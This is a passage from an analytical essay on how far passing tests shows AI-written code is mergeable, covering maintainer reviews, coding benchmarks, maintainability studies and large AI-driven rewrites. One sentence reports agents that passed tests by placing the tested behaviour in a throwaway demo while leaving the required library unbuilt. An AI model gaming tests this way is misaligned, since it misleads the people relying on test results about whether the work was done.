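Many benchmark builders deliberately exclude unstated requirements to be fair to the systems they test. *Relic* (2026) argues that examiners may hide test inputs but not requirements. If a specification requires a program to read JSON and CSV files, a hidden test may use a JSON file that the program's author has never seen, but it shouldn't use a third format. *BackendForge* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule. An AI reviewer discards every candidate test whose requirement is neither stated in the task's documents nor an unavoidable consequence of them. For instance, it must discard a test of list order if the documents don't specify the order.

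This policy prevents false fails like those in SWE-bench Verified. But it also makes premise 2 true by removing the needs that tests would have missed, and the resulting requests are unlike most requests between colleagues. For example, Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, in which the agent must write a faster version of a library for comparing networks. The request specifies that `1` and `True` must count as equal, lists the features the agent can leave out, and requires the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

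*ICAE-Bench* (2026) hides the requirements that are hardest to guess, such as deliberate misspellings and obscure constants, and prepares an answer to each for agents that ask. This measures whether an agent asks questions, but not whether it would notice a second faulty function without help.

### 296 AI patches under review

The most direct way to find out what the tests miss is to show passing patches to the people who decide what to merge. METR (2026) did this with four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

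They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years earlier, so that METR could see how strict they were with acceptable code.

The reviews took place on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood when the issue was open. METR didn't reveal who had written each patch, though the maintainers knew that some authors were human. They may have guessed some authors by remembering a merged patch or recognising an AI model's habits. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches because nobody had asked the agents to write proper tests.

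The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. It counted patches that had failed the tests as rejected. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

The average rates in the table follow from these two gaps.

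| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attempts | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Merged human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR concludes that roughly half of such patches would not be merged even after the adjustment. This is slightly pessimistic, since the adjusted rejection rate calculated from these averages is about 42%.

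Counting every failed patch as rejected made little difference. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers recorded one main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or didn't resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's standards.

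Only part of the gap therefore counts against premise 2. A patch with an ordinary bug is a false pass, which is a problem for premise 1, and a correct but needlessly long patch is a problem for premise 3. METR has no separate category for unstated requirements. If a maintainer had rejected the half-finished username repair, the reason could have been recorded under functionality or quality.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue required. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them, and maintainers objected only to their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models.

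The adjusted gap also varied between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences could reflect the projects' standards or how strict their reviewers were.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so this could be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the gap was narrowing.

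The size of the gap is better established, but it was measured under unusual conditions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work. Even Django's username repair went back to its author once before the merge. The maintainers also couldn't run the automated tests and style checks they usually rely on. METR expects better instructions would solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

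The results are also old for this field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified has since reached 97%. It is unknown how many of the newer models' patches these maintainers would accept.

### Maintainers who reject merged code

Maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. A sceptic could therefore dismiss the whole comparison, because merge decisions seem to depend more on the reviewer's taste or mood than on the code.

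But inconsistent reviewing doesn't explain why the acceptance rate was 68% for human patches and about 40% for AI patches. If reviewers can't tell the two apart, their inconsistency lowers both rates. A maintainer who recognised a merged patch might have been kinder to it, which would exaggerate the gap. The human sample is also small. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be roughly 15 points at 54% and 29 at 80%. It would disappear only if the true rate for human patches were about 39%.

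METR also tried a more lenient measure, which counted a patch as acceptable if the maintainers estimated it was at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. About 85% of the human patches met this threshold, so the maintainers' disagreements with past decisions were mostly about finishing touches. The AI models' results were much the same as when METR used the merge decision.

A better objection is that authors had already revised the human patches after review, while the AI patches were first drafts. This probably explains some of the gap, so the study is a poor comparison of people with AI systems. But the objection doesn't help premise 2, because the drafts passed all the benchmark's tests, just as the revised patches did.

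This inconsistency makes a maintainer's decision an unreliable measure of whether any one patch is ready to merge. Decisions across hundreds of patches can still show that code may pass the tests without being ready.

### Forty hours per task

Maintainers can be more consistent if they write down in advance what they would insist on. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built this way. Its first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than twenty developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in total.

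The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the rest as a human contributor would. Each task has a rubric, a list of written criteria for grading the patch. The maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails a *blocking* criterion, such as correct behaviour or a limit on which files the patch may change. *Non-blocking* criteria cover qualities like readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch receives the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

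| What the criterion covers | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, an AI model first adapts them to details such as the function names in the patch |
| Existing behaviour, build and style rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the old code, as Django also requires |
| Scope | Limits on the files and number of lines changed, sometimes with an AI check of what the changes do |
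| Code quality | An AI model compares the patch with a written criterion |

To find gaps in the rubric, each author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution. Each also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference solution, to make sure the rubric didn't reject it.

Version 2.0, from October 2026, puts more weight on unstated requirements. Cognition groups them under "thoroughness", the conditions for correctness that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code. One of its examples is a bug that the request describes in one code path but that also exists in a sibling path, as with the two username checks. The new tasks have 43% more blocking criteria than those in version 1.0.

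When version 1.0 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A few months later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks of the revised version 1.1. The table shows how Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models scored when Cognition moved to version 2.0.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
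| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best score on version 2.0, 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The four models in the table were within about 10 points of each other on version 1.1 but are 28 points apart on version 2.0. This could mean they differ more in thoroughness than in following instructions. But the reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, so part of the wider spread may come from the size of the tasks.

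When the score is 49%, probably more than 49% of the patches clear every blocking criterion, because patches that do so usually lose some points on the other criteria. The score is therefore not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models, including SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the model by citing its 50.0% score on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a point behind a much more expensive rival. Seven weeks later, Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0, on which SWE-2 scored less than half as much, so the company evidently didn't design the new version to make its own model look good.

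A more serious problem is that Cognition keeps the tasks private. This prevents models from learning the answers in training, but outsiders can't check whether the blocking criteria describe what a contributor should have inferred or only what one maintainer likes. At least one criterion, in a logging task, rejects code that behaves correctly. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but they apply that figure to false passes in one place and to all grading errors in another. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which takes its results from Cognition, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

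### Rules that only one company knows

Models can learn many open-source conventions from maintainers' public discussions, but companies often have rules that no outsider has seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies. In one task, an invoicing program charges no tax, and the agent must make it charge the right amount. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, and some customers are exempt. The request describes these rules, but the agent has to find out how the existing code represents them.

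Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, did best of the eight systems, succeeding in 31 of 80 attempts (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra came second with 27. With only ten tasks and eight attempts at each, this difference is far too small to rank the two. The result suggests that strong agents still fail often on such code. It doesn't show that unstated requirements caused the failures, because Specific Labs requires everything it tests to be stated or reasonably discoverable, and the tasks are also difficult in other ways.

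### Once somebody writes the requirement down

Defenders of premise 2 can point out that an unstated requirement becomes testable as soon as someone states it. One more line of test code would cover the second username check. FrontierCode uses ordinary tests wherever a test can check the requirement. On this view, maintainers' rejections show that existing test suites are incomplete, and the remedy is to write better ones.

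This is true of most requirements taken one at a time. But somebody has to notice a requirement before anyone can write a test for it, and how hard it is to notice depends on who already knows about it. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (2023) sorts hidden assumptions by who knows about them, and the history of Django's username check has examples of each kind.

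- **Everyone knows it, but nobody wrote it down.** People with ordinary usernames must still be able to log in after the repair. Anyone on the project would confirm this if asked.
- **It is written down, but some people haven't seen it.** Grosse's report omitted the underscore, which Django's code permits. A contributor can find such a rule by searching.
- **Almost nobody is aware of it.** The original pattern relied on `$` matching only at the very end of a name. The authors of the sixteen test names evidently didn't suspect that this was false, so asking them would not have helped.

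In FrontierCode, even 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task wasn't always enough to find every requirement. Further reviews by people and AI systems often found cases that the solutions merged by projects didn't handle. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution now differs from the merged one. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) also describes further checks after human reviewers have approved a task. Four AI models attempt the task, and the reviewers then study the results for defects in it that the reference solution hadn't exposed.

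General instructions take much less work to write than a list for each task, because a project can write "look for the same fault elsewhere" once and give it to every contributor. The security reminder in Wu and colleagues' experiment was a general instruction, and it helped most of the models. But to test whether a contributor has followed such an instruction, somebody still has to find the other places where the fault occurs.

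A list of requirements can be complete for a contest problem, because the setter fixes the inputs and nobody uses the program afterwards, but a list for software in use can always grow. *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements* (2012) notes that the people who commission a system can't foresee every condition under which it will run. They reason from what is normally true, for example that every customer has an address, and notice the assumption only when an exception turns up. A project can manage without a complete list by concentrating on requirements that would do serious damage if violated, and adding a test each time a user discovers another requirement. A passed suite then shows that the program meets the needs people have noticed so far, which is less than premise 2 requires.

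Stating a requirement can also change what a test measures. If the request mentions both username checks, fixing both shows only that the programmer can follow instructions. When only a hidden test covers the second check, passing is evidence that the programmer thought of it unprompted. FrontierCode can test for thoroughness only through such unstated requirements. However, the examiner must think of the requirement first and be confident that a competent contributor would too.

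Showing the tests to an AI agent can make matters worse. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to build a software library, which is code for other programs to use. Agents with access to the tests passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, and left the library unused or missing. Agents without access built too little of the library.

Some unstated requirements also depend on a decision that the contributor can't make. Before Django's fix, somebody could have registered as "joe" plus a line break. The site might leave that account alone, lock its owner out, or delete the line break, which would cause a conflict if another user is already called "joe". A good contributor notices the problem and asks, but nobody can write the test until the maintainers choose.

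## Maintainability and design, which show only when code is changed

Premise 3 is that only code's present behaviour matters. This holds in a contest, where nobody works on the program again. But production code often stays in use for years, and people keep changing it. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

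Maintainability is how easily and safely people can make those changes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) quotes the international standard ISO 25010, which defines it as the effectiveness and efficiency with which someone can modify a product. Maintainability depends largely on design, which is how the programmer splits a program into parts and how much each part relies on the details of the others. The design determines how many places a change affects and how much a programmer must understand before making it. Technical debt is the extra work that a convenient shortcut causes later.

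### Two programs that no test can tell apart

Here is Django's pair of username checks, simplified and with both patterns repaired:

```python
import re

def valid_username(name):
    return re.match(r"^[\w.@+-]+\Z", name) is not None

def valid_ascii_username(name):
    return re.match(r"^[\w.@+-]+\Z", name, re.ASCII) is not None
```

Another programmer might write the pattern only once:

```python
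import re

ALLOWED = r"^[\w.@+-]+\Z"

def valid_username(name):
    return re.match(ALLOWED, name) is not None

def valid_ascii_username(name):
    return re.match(ALLOWED, name, re.ASCII) is not None
```

Both versions accept and reject the same names, so any test of their behaviour gives the same result for both. Even the exhaustive testing that Dijkstra ruled out as too slow wouldn't distinguish them. No test case is missing here, unlike under premises 1 and 2, where a tester who thinks of the missing case can add it to the suite.

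Suppose the website decides to allow apostrophes, so that "o'connell" can register. A programmer has to edit one line in the second version but two in the first, where the two checks will give different results if the programmer forgets one. The half-finished repair in the previous section was this kind of mistake. If the checks had shared a pattern, one correction would have fixed both.

The second version isn't better for every change, though. To ban `+` only from names in plain English letters, a programmer could edit one pattern in the first version but would have to undo the sharing in the second. Maintainability depends on which changes come later, and whoever writes the code has to guess what those will be.

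FrontierCode, the benchmark that grades patches by maintainers' written criteria, includes a real case. The task comes from a C++ tool for checking data formats. The agent had to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING`, which puts "warning:" in front of a message and sends it to standard error, the channel for a program's error messages. It then had to use the helper for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper (the wording here is simplified):

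```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

Today both versions print the same text in the same place. If somebody later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, the second version will put the first line in the file and leave the rest on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion.

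That is strict, since the agent was asked to always send warnings to standard error, and the redirection may never happen. But the agent was also asked to put all warning output behind the helper, and the second version leaves part of it outside.

A tester could detect the difference by temporarily replacing the helper with one that writes to a file. However, this would test a modified program, and the tester would have to predict the modification. The studies below measure maintainability in a similar way, by having someone change the code and recording how the change goes. Computing a score from the unchanged code takes less work.

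### Scores computed from the code

*Cyclomatic complexity*, a common score, counts the independent routes through a function. A function without branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. The Maintainability Index combines several such measures into one number. CodeHealth, a commercial score from CodeScene, rates files from 1 to 10 and deducts points for more than 25 kinds of awkward code.

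Complexity scores miss both examples above. Neither version of the warning has any branches, so they get the same score. A search for duplicated code might not find the repeated username pattern either. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) says that the analyser SonarQube usually reports duplication only when at least ten statements or 100 words and symbols are repeated.

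Different scores can also lead to opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues compared code from 20 AI models with human code for the same tasks. Fifteen of the models did better than the humans on Pylint, which mostly checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. They concluded that the AI code looked tidy but was too complex. Borg and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they ran a different checker on Java code. The code that people had written with AI assistants was less complex but had more stylistic clutter.

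An average score can rise while the code becomes more work to maintain. One participant in the experiment by Borg and colleagues used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines. Most of the addition was comments, tests and a large library. The next programmer had several times as much to look through, but the result had the second-highest CodeHealth score in its group because the score is an average weighted by file size.

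### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents' early design choices affect their later work by making them repeatedly extend their own code. Each of its 36 problems has several stages, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that built its first version around Python has a lot to rewrite. At each stage, the agent sees only the new specification and its existing code, not the earlier conversation or the tests.

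None of the 15 models completed any of the problems. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Tests from earlier stages still apply at later ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only the tests that each stage added, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. It rose in 77% of runs, because agents tended to add branches to existing functions instead of writing new ones. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, and it rose over time in only 53% of those projects. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as "verbose", a measure of redundant and duplicated lines.

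The comparison with people is rough because established projects are very different from programs an agent has just written from scratch, and because the researchers based some of their redundancy rules on wasteful code that agents had produced. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, but the programs are also larger in later stages and would cost more to extend even if they were well designed.

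Another experiment makes it doubtful that erosion caused the agents to fail. Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a list of bad habits to avoid. Erosion fell by between 34% and 58%, but none of the models passed more stages, and GPT 5.5's pass rate dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%. Each stage also cost more. Either cleaner code of this kind doesn't help agents much, or its benefits take longer to appear than the three to eight stages tested.

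Chen and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-CI, starts from existing code written by humans. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with a project as it stood on one date and must reproduce its behaviour from a later date, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes afterwards. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent implements them. The benchmark now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

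Most of the 20 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones. The benchmark gives later rounds more weight, on the theory that good early decisions make later changes easier. But agents tend to meet the easy requirements first, so failures in later rounds may have little to do with earlier design.

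Chen and colleagues found that agents changed fewer lines than people did on tasks the agents solved, while Orlanski and colleagues found the agents' code bloated. Both findings could be right, because adding a branch to an existing function is a short change, but many such changes lead to long functions and repeated code. The human changes in SWE-CI also came from months of real development, and may include work that the tests don't check.

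Other benchmarks also show a decline over long sequences of changes. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates fell from 80% to 38% in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which chains an agent's changes across 98 milestones. We cannot attribute such a decline to the agents' earlier code without knowing how they would have done with better code.

### The same task on human code and on AI code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the functions involved, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour but didn't already solve the benchmark's task. The same model then attempted that task once on the agent's version and once on the original human version.

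The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the model worked on the agent's version instead of the human one.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

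The FeatBench figures come from only 16 tasks, so they are weak evidence. Overall, though, the agents did worse on AI-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of these it was the human-written one.

Poor structure may not be the reason, since four standard measures of the rewritten functions' complexity and length didn't predict which version would do better. The clearest clue in the code was whether the agent's version changed how the function checked input or handled errors. For example, it might return `None` where the human version stopped with an error. When the agent's version had such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.8 times as high.

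But a function that returns `None` instead of stopping behaves differently. The existing tests missed this difference, and the next task exposed it. Part of the gap therefore comes from a failure of premise 1 and is not evidence about premise 3, though it is unclear how large that part is. An AI judge traced the failed test to such a difference in about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the other failures remain unexplained. The human code and its repair may also have been in the models' training data, which would have made the human version easier for them to work on.

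### Programmers who inherit AI-assisted code

In late 2024, Borg and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional programmers. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a small Java web application for recipes, 39 written with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

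The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the rest. Times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. CodeHealth scores were almost equal, at 8.49 for extensions of AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others, and tests covered about 70% of the code in both cases.

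This is the best evidence that AI assistance does no great harm to maintainability, because the researchers assigned the code at random and measured how long people took to change it. It doesn't rule out harm. A slowdown of 38 minutes would be about a fifth of the usual time. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are the participants' own estimates. Several found the second task too simple, and bad design is unlikely to cause much trouble in a single small change.

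Most of the AI users worked with tools that complete lines or answer questions, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. These users also chose what AI output to keep, which an agent's user may do less carefully. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score, but the main result doesn't depend on that score.

### 806 projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues studied real projects over a longer period. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and some projects store instruction files for it alongside their code. The researchers used the date these files first appeared to identify when 806 open-source projects adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that showed no sign of using it, then compared how the adopters changed after adoption with how the others changed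 over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences.

| Monthly measure | Average change after adoption | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded changes (commits) | +3% | Easily |
| Lines of code added | +29% | Unlikely |
| Warnings from SonarQube | +30% | Very unlikely |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | Plausibly |
| Code complexity | +42% | Very unlikely |

Projects added several times as many lines of code in the first month (Shen and colleagues put the increase at 281%), but the gain was gone after two months, while the extra complexity and warnings remained. The estimates adjust for project size, so more code alone doesn't explain the rise in complexity. He, Miller and colleagues also found that higher complexity and more warnings led to fewer added lines later, and they conclude that technical debt cancelled the gain in speed.

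That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Projects chose to adopt Cursor, perhaps just before a burst of work that would have faded after two months anyway. The files show that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much the project used it. Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools, and half of the adopters had three contributors or fewer. Lines added is a poor measure of progress, since a programmer who replaces 200 lines with 20 has often improved the program.

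The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Borg and colleagues timed people making one change to a small application, so they could have missed maintenance problems that build up over months. He, Miller and colleagues followed projects for long enough to see such problems, but they inferred them from complexity scores and line counts. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to randomise which projects use AI and follow them for a year or more.

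### If AI can rewrite the code cheaply

Defenders of premise 3 can argue that maintainability mattered because people had to read and edit code by hand. If an agent can understand tangled code without difficulty, or replace the whole program for a few dollars, a bad design does almost no harm. Agents have already rewritten some very large programs, as the next section describes.

The first version of the argument, that agents can cope with tangled code, can be tested directly. Researchers could make tangled copies of well-designed programs without altering their behaviour, then have the same agents make the same long series of changes to both versions. If the agents succeeded as often on the tangled code, at the same cost and without introducing more faults, the argument would hold for code that only agents maintain.

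None of the studies above did this, and their indirect evidence is mixed. Agents broke working features in SWE-CI and did somewhat worse when they built on AI code. But complexity didn't predict those failures, and the cleaner code in SlopCodeBench didn't help the agents pass more stages. Agents still make mistakes when they change code, but it isn't clear how much bad structure contributes. The strongest models of late 2026 may also perform better than the ones studied, since newer models did better on SWE-CI.

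The second version, that agents can simply replace the program, depends on the tests. Someone who replaces a program needs to know which of its behaviours to keep, and the tests cover only some of them. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, agents doing small-scale rewrites changed how functions handled errors while passing every existing test. The same could happen to Django's username checks, because their tests include no name that *starts* with a line break. A rewritten version could accept such names and still pass.

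## How far stronger automatic checks can go

Suppose a programmer rewrites Django's username checks, and the new version accepts names that start with a line break, which the old version rejected. The programmer could catch this without writing a test for it, because the old version still exists. A script can generate a million names, run both versions on each and report every name on which they disagree. People who infer programming skill from tests can therefore reply that if ordinary tests miss too much, programmers should build stronger automatic checks. The main candidates, roughly from weakest to strongest, are comparison with an existing program, rules tested on generated inputs, and machine-checked proof.

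### An existing program as the oracle

When the task is to replace a program without changing what it does, the old program is right by definition, whereas Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, a second program for the same task, may be wrong. The old program also gives an answer for every input, including those that no specification mentions. Checking this kind of production work is therefore close to checking a contest entry, where the setter's reference solution provides the correct outputs.

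The Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that Cognition quotes works this way. The agent writes a faster version of NetworkX, a Python library, which must determine whether two networks are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. A hidden grader compares the agent's version with NetworkX 3.4.2 on many kinds of network, including empty ones and ones with isolated nodes. Like a contest checker, the grader also tests whether the proposed matchings between nodes are valid.

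The grader then times the program on random networks of 300 nodes, each with exactly five connections. The required 5,000-fold speedup is a geometric mean, so a program that is 1,000 times as fast on one pair and 25,000 times as fast on another just qualifies. The timing covers only this type of network, so a program could pass and still be slow on others, just as the contest program is fast on random trees but slow on a chain.

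Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games can check their work without relying on a sample of inputs. They compile their version and compare the machine code with the original game's, byte for byte. If every byte matches, the two programs behave identically on all inputs, although the new source code may still be unreadable. Most replacement programs can't meet this standard, because a new language or design produces different machine code.

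### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. Many of Bun's crashes came from errors such as using memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects such errors except in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new code.

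Bun's test suite is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test either version. On Linux, its 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The tests captured much of the old version's behavior, though they didn't compare the two programs directly. Sumner merged the new version once it passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

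By July 2026, eight weeks after the merge, people had found 19 regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

| What changed | When it caused trouble |
|---|---|
| Rust removed a necessary step because it was inside a check that runs only in test builds | In the released program, during some live page updates |
| Zig ignored a leftover byte, but Rust stopped with an error | When certain text files had an odd number of bytes |
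| A temporary value cut the maximum number of stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272 | In very large projects |
| Colour codes were processed after the text was filled in, not before | When an update menu showed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` |

Running both versions side by side would have exposed any of these faults, but only on an input that triggered it. Nineteen faults is still few for about 780,000 lines of Rust, though the count includes only those people had noticed before the official release.

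The old program also had bugs, and Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 that remain in the last Zig version. A strict comparison would have flagged all 128 fixes as faults, just as it would have flagged Django's corrected username check for starting to reject "joe" followed by a line break.

### Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js

In February 2026, an engineering manager at Cloudflare directed AI models to build vinext, a replacement for Vercel's popular website framework, Next.js. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner puts the cost at about $1,100 and credits Next.js's thorough documentation and thousands of tests, some of which the project copied. Vinext covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface and had more than 1,700 Vitest tests and 380 browser tests. Faulkner called it experimental, but a customer was already using it on a public website.

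Security problems emerged within days. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the security company's AI bug-finder returned 45 findings overnight. A researcher confirmed 24 by hand, including four rated critical, though several had the same cause. Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes a way around vinext's login checks. All three sources stood to gain from the publicity, and some of their findings overlap, but Hacktron published working attacks.

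In the worst case, two visitors' requests overlapped and one visitor received data from the other's session. The tests had missed this because they sent one request at a time.

Another flaw was in the cache, which stores responses for reuse. Next.js doesn't share a stored response between visitors if the request contains login details. According to Hacktron, this rule appears in neither the Next.js documentation nor its tests. The new framework ignored login details when it looked up stored responses, so it could send the first visitor's profile to everyone.

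Another flaw let visitors reach pages that should have required a login. In web addresses, `%61` stands for "a" and `%25` for "%". When a visitor requested `/%2561dmin`, vinext decoded it to `/%61dmin`, which didn't look like an administrator's page, so the login check let it through. Vinext then decoded the address again to `/admin` and served the page.

Next.js handles all three cases correctly, so it could have served as the oracle, supplying the right answer for each. But a tester would still have had to choose the inputs, by sending overlapping requests, logging in as two different users, or encoding an address twice.

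The two projects also differed in how much of the old design they kept. Claude translated Bun file by file, which preserved many unwritten rules. Vinext had a different structure from the original, with five places where requests could enter, so its developers had to rediscover such rules. This may explain some of the difference in results, but the fault counts aren't comparable. Outsiders attacked vinext in its first weeks, while Bun's team reported its own regressions and didn't list what its 11 rounds of security review had found.

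Both projects support the claim that agents can now replace large programs cheaply when good tests exist. However, the vinext flaws show that a replacement can lose protections that the old program's users unknowingly relied on.

### Rules and generated inputs

Often there is no old program to compare with. A tester can instead state a rule that every correct result must obey, run the program on many generated inputs, and check that each result obeys the rule. Programmers call this property-based testing.

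Suppose a function must sort a list of whole numbers. Checking only that the output is in order is not enough, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass. The table shows four possible outputs for the input `[3, 1, 3]`.

| Output | In order? | Same length? | Same numbers, equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | Yes | No | No |
| `[1, 3]` | Yes | No | No |
| `[1, 1, 1]` | Yes | Yes | No |
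| `[1, 3, 3]` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For any list of whole numbers, exactly one output is in order and contains the same numbers equally often. These two rules are therefore a complete specification, and a short program can test them on 10,000 random lists:

```python
import random
from collections import Counter

def in_order(result):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))

for _ in range(10_000):
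    length = random.randint(0, 8)
    items = [random.randint(-5, 5) for _ in range(length)]
    result = my_sort(list(items))
    assert in_order(result)
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
```

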